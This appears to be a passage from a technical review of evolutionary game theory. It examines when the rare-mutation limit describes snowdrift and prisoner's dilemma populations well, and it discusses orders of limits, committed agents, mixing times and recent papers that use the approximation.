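*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses simulations to show how much can depend on the mutation rate when there are very many strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, who base each move on earlier rounds, and strong selection, the population spent more time in defection than in cooperation when the mutation rate was below 10⁻⁴ per individual per generation, but cooperated nearly all the time when it was between 0.005 and 0.05. Frequent mutation shortened the periods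 of defection by supplying strategies that can invade a population of defectors. In large populations it also maintained a diverse community of cooperative strategies, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperators, whom defectors can exploit. The embedded chain cannot represent such a community, because it allows only one strategy besides the latest mutant's.

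## Long-run behaviour when mutations are not rare enough

If mutations arrive more often than about once per absorption time, a snowdrift population is mixed much of the time and the rare-mutation limit describes it poorly. As the mutation rate μ rises, the long-run distribution moves from a homogeneous state to the coexistence equilibrium and then towards an even split. Taking μ to zero before taking the population size to infinity, rather than after, can be enough to change which of these a model predicts.

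### From all-cooperate to an even split

Example 2 with 100 players goes through the whole sequence. The numbers are based on the mutation rule of Antal and colleagues, under which half of all mutations leave the player's strategy unchanged.

| μ | Time in all-cooperate | Time in mixed states | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 64% | 36% | 88% |
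| 10⁻⁵ | 15% | 85% | 72% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 98% | 67% |

All-defect is missing from the table because its share is negligible at every μ.

Two waiting times explain the split. A mixed population takes about three million steps to lose its last defector. A population of cooperators acquires a defector every 2/μ steps on average, and about 38% of these mutants become established, so full cooperation lasts about 5.3/μ steps. At μ = 10⁻⁶ the population therefore alternates between about five million steps of full cooperation and three million steps of coexistence, and the average of 88% cooperators is typical of neither state. At μ = 10⁻⁴ full cooperation lasts only about 50,000 steps at a time, so the population is nearly always mixed.

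The two waiting times are equal at μ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. From there up to about 10⁻², the mutation rate hardly affects the mixture, which stays near two-thirds cooperators with the same spread as the quasi-stationary distribution.

At still higher rates, mutation starts to compete with selection. It pulls the population towards one half, since a random choice between two strategies produces each of them equally often. In a large population the pulls balance where

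(1 − μ) x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) = μ(x − 1/2).

In Example 2, the balance point is 66% cooperators at μ = 0.01, 60% at μ = 0.1 and 53% at μ = 0.5. Mutation and selection are about equally strong at μ = 1/7, where the population settles halfway between one half and two thirds cooperators. At μ = 1 the payoffs no longer matter, and the number of cooperators has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses.

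### Which limit comes first

The mutation rate at which the two waiting times are equal falls steeply as the population grows. In Example 2 it is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with 50 players, 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with 100 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 200. With μ fixed at 10⁻⁶, the population is homogeneous 99% of the time with 50 players, 64% with 100 and 0.03% with 200.

The long-run behaviour for rare mutations and large populations therefore depends on which limit is taken first. If μ goes to zero first, at fixed N, the population spends all its time in homogeneous states, and letting N grow afterwards only determines which one. If N goes to infinity first, at fixed μ, the population stays near a point that approaches x* as μ then goes to zero.

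*Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) gives the rates for both orders in two-strategy imitation models. In our notation, these rates depend on the barriers h_D and h_C.

| | μ to zero first | N to infinity first |
|---|---|---|
| Where the population is | in a homogeneous state | near x* |
| Weight of mixed states | of order μ | close to 1 |
| Weight of all-cooperate in Example 2 | close to 1 | falls like e^(−N/12) |
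| Weight of all-defect in Example 2 | falls like e^(−N/4) | falls like e^(−N/3) |

A population can leave a homogeneous state only by mutation, and in a coexistence game it can reach one only against selection. Leaving becomes the rarer event as μ goes to zero with N fixed, and reaching becomes the rarer event as N goes to infinity with μ fixed. When both change together, the outcome depends on how fast μ shrinks as N grows. In Example 2, if μ shrinks like e^(−cN), the population ends up homogeneous for c above 1/12 and mixed for c below it. If μ shrinks like any power of 1/N, including the often recommended 1/N², the population ends up mixed once N is large enough.

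### The long run and the ultralong run

The replicator equation describes a path over a finite time and does not directly describe either limit of the long-run distribution. Sandholm draws on earlier work, including a 2003 paper by Benaïm and Weibull, for two results that connect such paths with finite populations. Over any fixed period, a large enough population very probably stays close to the deterministic path. If mutation prevents absorption, the long-run distribution concentrates near the rest points of the average motion as N grows.

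In a coexistence game without mutation, the first fact is useful only until absorption. In Example 2, the absorption time is about 30,000 generations with 100 players and about 80 million with 200.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson model a population in which most of the randomness comes from mistakes in learning rather than from rare mutations. This noise stays bounded away from zero as the population grows. They distinguish the long run, in which a population settles at some equilibrium, from the ultralong run, in which it has had time to leave equilibria and find others. In a coordination game, noisy learning greatly shortens the wait for the ultralong run, because leaving an equilibrium takes only one mutation instead of many at once.

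In a snowdrift game, by contrast, the population is a mixture of cooperators and defectors in the long run. It is also mixed in the ultralong run unless mutations are rare enough. In that case, the population is homogeneous most of the time in the ultralong run, which begins only after roughly one absorption time.

### Reasons for each choice

One reason to let μ go to zero first is convenience, since only fixation probabilities are then needed. Another is that, as Sandholm suggests, genetic mutations may be extremely rare, which would make this the better order of limits for biological models.

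Binmore and Samuelson argue that people in economic settings experiment and make mistakes too often for mistakes to be treated as vanishingly rare, so the analysis should rely on population size instead. Antal and colleagues similarly argue that in cultural settings, humans and higher animals often try new strategies.

Both arguments seem reasonable for their intended settings, but neither settles the matter for coexistence games. Mutations are "exceptional" only if the time between them is long compared with the absorption time. With one mutation in a billion steps (μ = 10⁻⁹), a population of 200 playing Example 2 is still mixed about three quarters of the time. Conversely, a small group of people who experiment once in 10,000 steps may be homogeneous most of the time if selection is weak. The choice of limit should therefore depend on N, μ and the barrier rather than on whether the setting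 is labelled "biological" or "economic".

### Models in which the order does not matter

The two limits conflict because imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, studies individuals who choose a noisy best response instead. Under logit choice, for instance, someone who reconsiders picks a strategy with the probability that the Fermi function assigns to its payoff advantage, whether or not anyone else plays it, so no state is absorbing. Sandholm proves that in two-strategy games the long-run distribution has the same limiting behaviour whichever limit is taken first, and also when noise and population size change together. For a snowdrift game, the predicted long-run outcome in each case is the mixture of the two strategies.

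In this result, "small noise" under logit choice corresponds to β going to infinity, so even the drift that eliminates strategies in the Fermi process disappears. The rare-mutation limit instead keeps β fixed and removes only the mutations.

In best-response models, the population can overshoot the mixture of strategies. Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Conflict under Inertia*, points out that the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob selects the mixture in hawk-dove games only if adjustment is slow enough to avoid this. If a population of defectors all switched to cooperation at once, they would then all have a reason to switch back. Random timing prevents this, as in a 1997 model by Oechssler in which each player gets the chance to adjust with a fixed probability per period. Adding a fixed cost of switching strategies to the model reduced the need for slow adjustment but did not remove it.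 When Norman let the cost vary at random between players and over time, the mixture was selected for a wide class of cost distributions, provided the average cost was high enough.

In imitation models, the order of the small-mutation and large-population limits stops mattering if a few players never change strategy. In Sandholm's 2012 model, at least one committed agent plays each strategy, so both strategies are always available to copy. For large N, the population then spends nearly all its time near x*, whether the mutation rate goes to zero before or after N goes to infinity, or is zero from the start.

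Even two committed players can have a large effect. Suppose the population in Example 2 has 100 ordinary players, one committed cooperator and one committed defector, with no mutation and with payoffs coming only from the ordinary players. All the ordinary players then cooperate in fewer than one step in 100,000. Without the two committed players, the rare-mutation limit gives this state almost 100% of the time. The difference arises because, when everyone else cooperates, some player meets and copies the committed defector about once in 160 steps, which has the same effect as a very high mutation rate. Using the rare-mutation limit therefore also means assuming that the population has no committed players.

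Sandholm proves these results for two strategies and conjectures that they extend to more.

### How quickly the long-run distribution becomes relevant

A long-run distribution is of little use if the population takes too long to approach it. *Mixing Times in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) measures this delay by the mixing time, which is the time until the total variation distance between the population's current probability distribution and the long-run one falls to a chosen value, usually 1/4.

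One study compared two symmetric games with 100 players and a mutation rate of 1/101. In the coexistence game, each strategy earns 2 against the other and 1 against itself. Stronger selection shortened this game's mixing time because it moves the population towards the mix of strategies where it spends most of its time in the long run. Without mutation, stronger selection would lengthen the absorption time.

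In the coordination game, each strategy earns 2 against itself and 1 against the other, and the effects are reversed. Selection speeds up fixation, but the long-run distribution has a peak near each edge, and a population that starts at one peak has to cross to the other against selection. Black and colleagues calculated this slow leak with the WKB method. If half of the long-run probability belongs on each side and all of it starts on one, the distance after time t is about e^(−Et)/2, where E is the rate at which the imbalance decays. The mixing time for a distance ε is therefore

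t_mix = ln(1/(2ε)) / E.

E shrinks exponentially with N, so the mixing time grows exponentially. The formula agreed well with numerical solutions except in small populations. Antal and colleagues warn of the same problem for coordination games under strong selection and rare mutation, where even a very long observation may not give a representative sample.

The result for the coexistence game depends on the high mutation rate. At 1/101, a homogeneous population of 100 gets a mutant within a couple of hundred steps and soon moves to the mixture. In Example 2 at μ = 10⁻⁸, the long-run distribution is almost entirely all-cooperate, and a population that starts in the mixture needs about four million steps to come within 1/4 of it. That delay is essentially the absorption time, so slightly stronger selection lengthens it. A population that starts with everyone defecting takes longer, some 300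 million steps, to produce a cooperator who becomes established. Stronger selection shortens this wait because it makes a mutant cooperator more likely to become established.

In coexistence games, lowering the mutation rate μ makes the rare-mutation limit a more accurate description of the long-run distribution, but a population that starts in the wrong homogeneous state then takes longer to approach that distribution.

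### Calculating without the limit

With two strategies, a computer can calculate the exact long-run distribution for any N, β and μ in one pass through the compositions, so no approximation is needed. This takes hardly more work than calculating the two fixation probabilities that the rare-mutation limit requires.

Antal and colleagues proved that, at every mutation rate, cooperation is more common on average than defection exactly when a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2). Their proof starts from the case where the two sides are equal. The payoff difference at j cooperators is then the negative of the difference at N − j. This makes gaining a cooperator at j as likely as losing one at N − j, so the long-run distribution is symmetric around N/2. Raising a or b makes gains more likely and losses less likely everywhere, which shifts the average towards cooperation.

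The argument requires that payoffs from different opponents add up and that the updating rule depends only on payoff differences. The Fermi process meets both conditions. The Moran process with fitness 1 − w + wπ meets the second only approximately, when selection is weak.

Populations that behave very differently can satisfy the same inequality. In Example 1 with 100 players, defectors are more common at every μ below 1. When μ is very small, everyone defects 73% of the time and everyone cooperates the rest of the time, while at moderate μ the population is a lasting mixture with 51% defectors.

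With three strategies, even the answer to the simpler question can change with μ. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) considers a repeated game between unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, who copy their partner's last move. When mutations are rare, unconditional cooperators never make up more than a third of the population on average. When mutations are frequent, their average share can exceed a third if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost, although they remain less common than tit-for-tat players.

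For many strategies the full chain is usually too large to solve. One remedy is to keep the small embedded chain but give long-lived mixtures a state of their own, which is the idea behind the hierarchical chains of Vasconcelos and colleagues (2017). Example 2 needs only three states:

- From all-defect, the population moves to the mixture at a rate of μ/2 times the chance that a lone cooperator becomes established, about 0.62.
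- From all-cooperate, it moves to the mixture at a rate of μ/2 times a lone defector's chance, about 0.38.
- From the mixture, it moves to all-cooperate about once in three million steps and to all-defect about once in 3 × 10¹⁶.

At μ = 10⁻⁶, these rates put the population in all-cooperate 64% of the time and in the mixture 36%, which matches the exact distribution. The shortcut fails when mutation is frequent enough to shift the mixture, or when the population is too small or selection too weak for a separate mixed phase to exist.

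### The limit in current research

Papers published in 2025 and 2026 still routinely use the rare-mutation limit, mostly with a sentence or two of justification. Whether this does any harm depends on whether any pair of strategies can coexist and on how large N times the smaller barrier is. Readers can check both from the published parameters.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* relies on the approximation being valid beyond the strict limit. It models 100 firms choosing between a high-profit and a conventional technology, with β = 0.1. In the first of its two games, the high-profit technology always pays more. In the second, a firm does better with the technology the other firm does not use, and the two technologies coexist, with 80% of firms using the high-profit one.

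The second game also has strategies for joining and honouring commitments. Among firms that join and would otherwise choose the high-profit technology, the payoffs between those that honour the commitment and those that break it are, before any incentives, exactly those of Example 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent for this pair is 1.25, so selection lengthens coexistence by only about half. The exponent is 0.5 for the two technologies on their own, and at most about 1.7 for any pair of the eight strategies. The exponential bound therefore hardly matters at these parameters, though it would matter a great deal at β = 1.

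Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, defend the rare-mutation limit as tractable, and as biologically plausible because genetic mutations are rare compared with selection and drift. In their game, groups of five share the return on members' contributions, and the rate of return depends on how many contribute. For some return functions, a rare cooperator earns less than the defectors, which rules out a coexistence game. They also test a function whose returns fall as contributions rise. With this function, whichever strategy is rare has the advantage near the point where cooperation becomes favoured. With 100 players and a selection intensity of 0.01, the exponent near that point is below 0.2, which is too small for coexistence to be an obstacle.

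The mutation rate of 0.001 in Wang and colleagues' simulations is a bigger departure from the limit. At this rate, without selection, a population of 100 whose mutants always switch strategy would be mixed about 60% of the time, whereas the derivation assumes that it spends "almost all of its time" in homogeneous states. The averages they report are less affected. For a constant return and weak selection, the limit overstates the deviation from an even split by about 40%, so if it predicted 55% cooperators, the true figure would be about 54%. That error is easy to overlook in a plot, but the limit would give a badly wrong estimate of how often the population was unanimous.

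Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, also avoid the rare-mutation limit, using the long-run distribution of the full chain. They compare updating rules in populations whose members differ from one another, at mutation rates from 0.001 to 0.1. The chain tracks which players cooperate, not only how many, so it has 2^N states (about a thousand for 10 players and a million for 20), and they use simulation for larger populations. Their result for imitation and Moran updating concerns games in which defectors outperform cooperators. These games do not produce the snowdrift game's stable mixture, so the exponential bound would not have been an obstacle to using the limit.

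Nowak contrasts simulations of large populations and frequent mutation with earlier studies of direct reciprocity, which typically used small populations and low or vanishing mutation rates. In repeated snowdrift games with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in almost every run. Players who remembered only one round usually fell short of that payoff in games where taking turns at cooperating pays more than constant cooperation. They settled into strategies that keep unequal roles for long periods, and more efficient turn-takers could not invade. Mutation at that rate did not move them to the efficient outcome, but simulations that began with turn-takers kept it.
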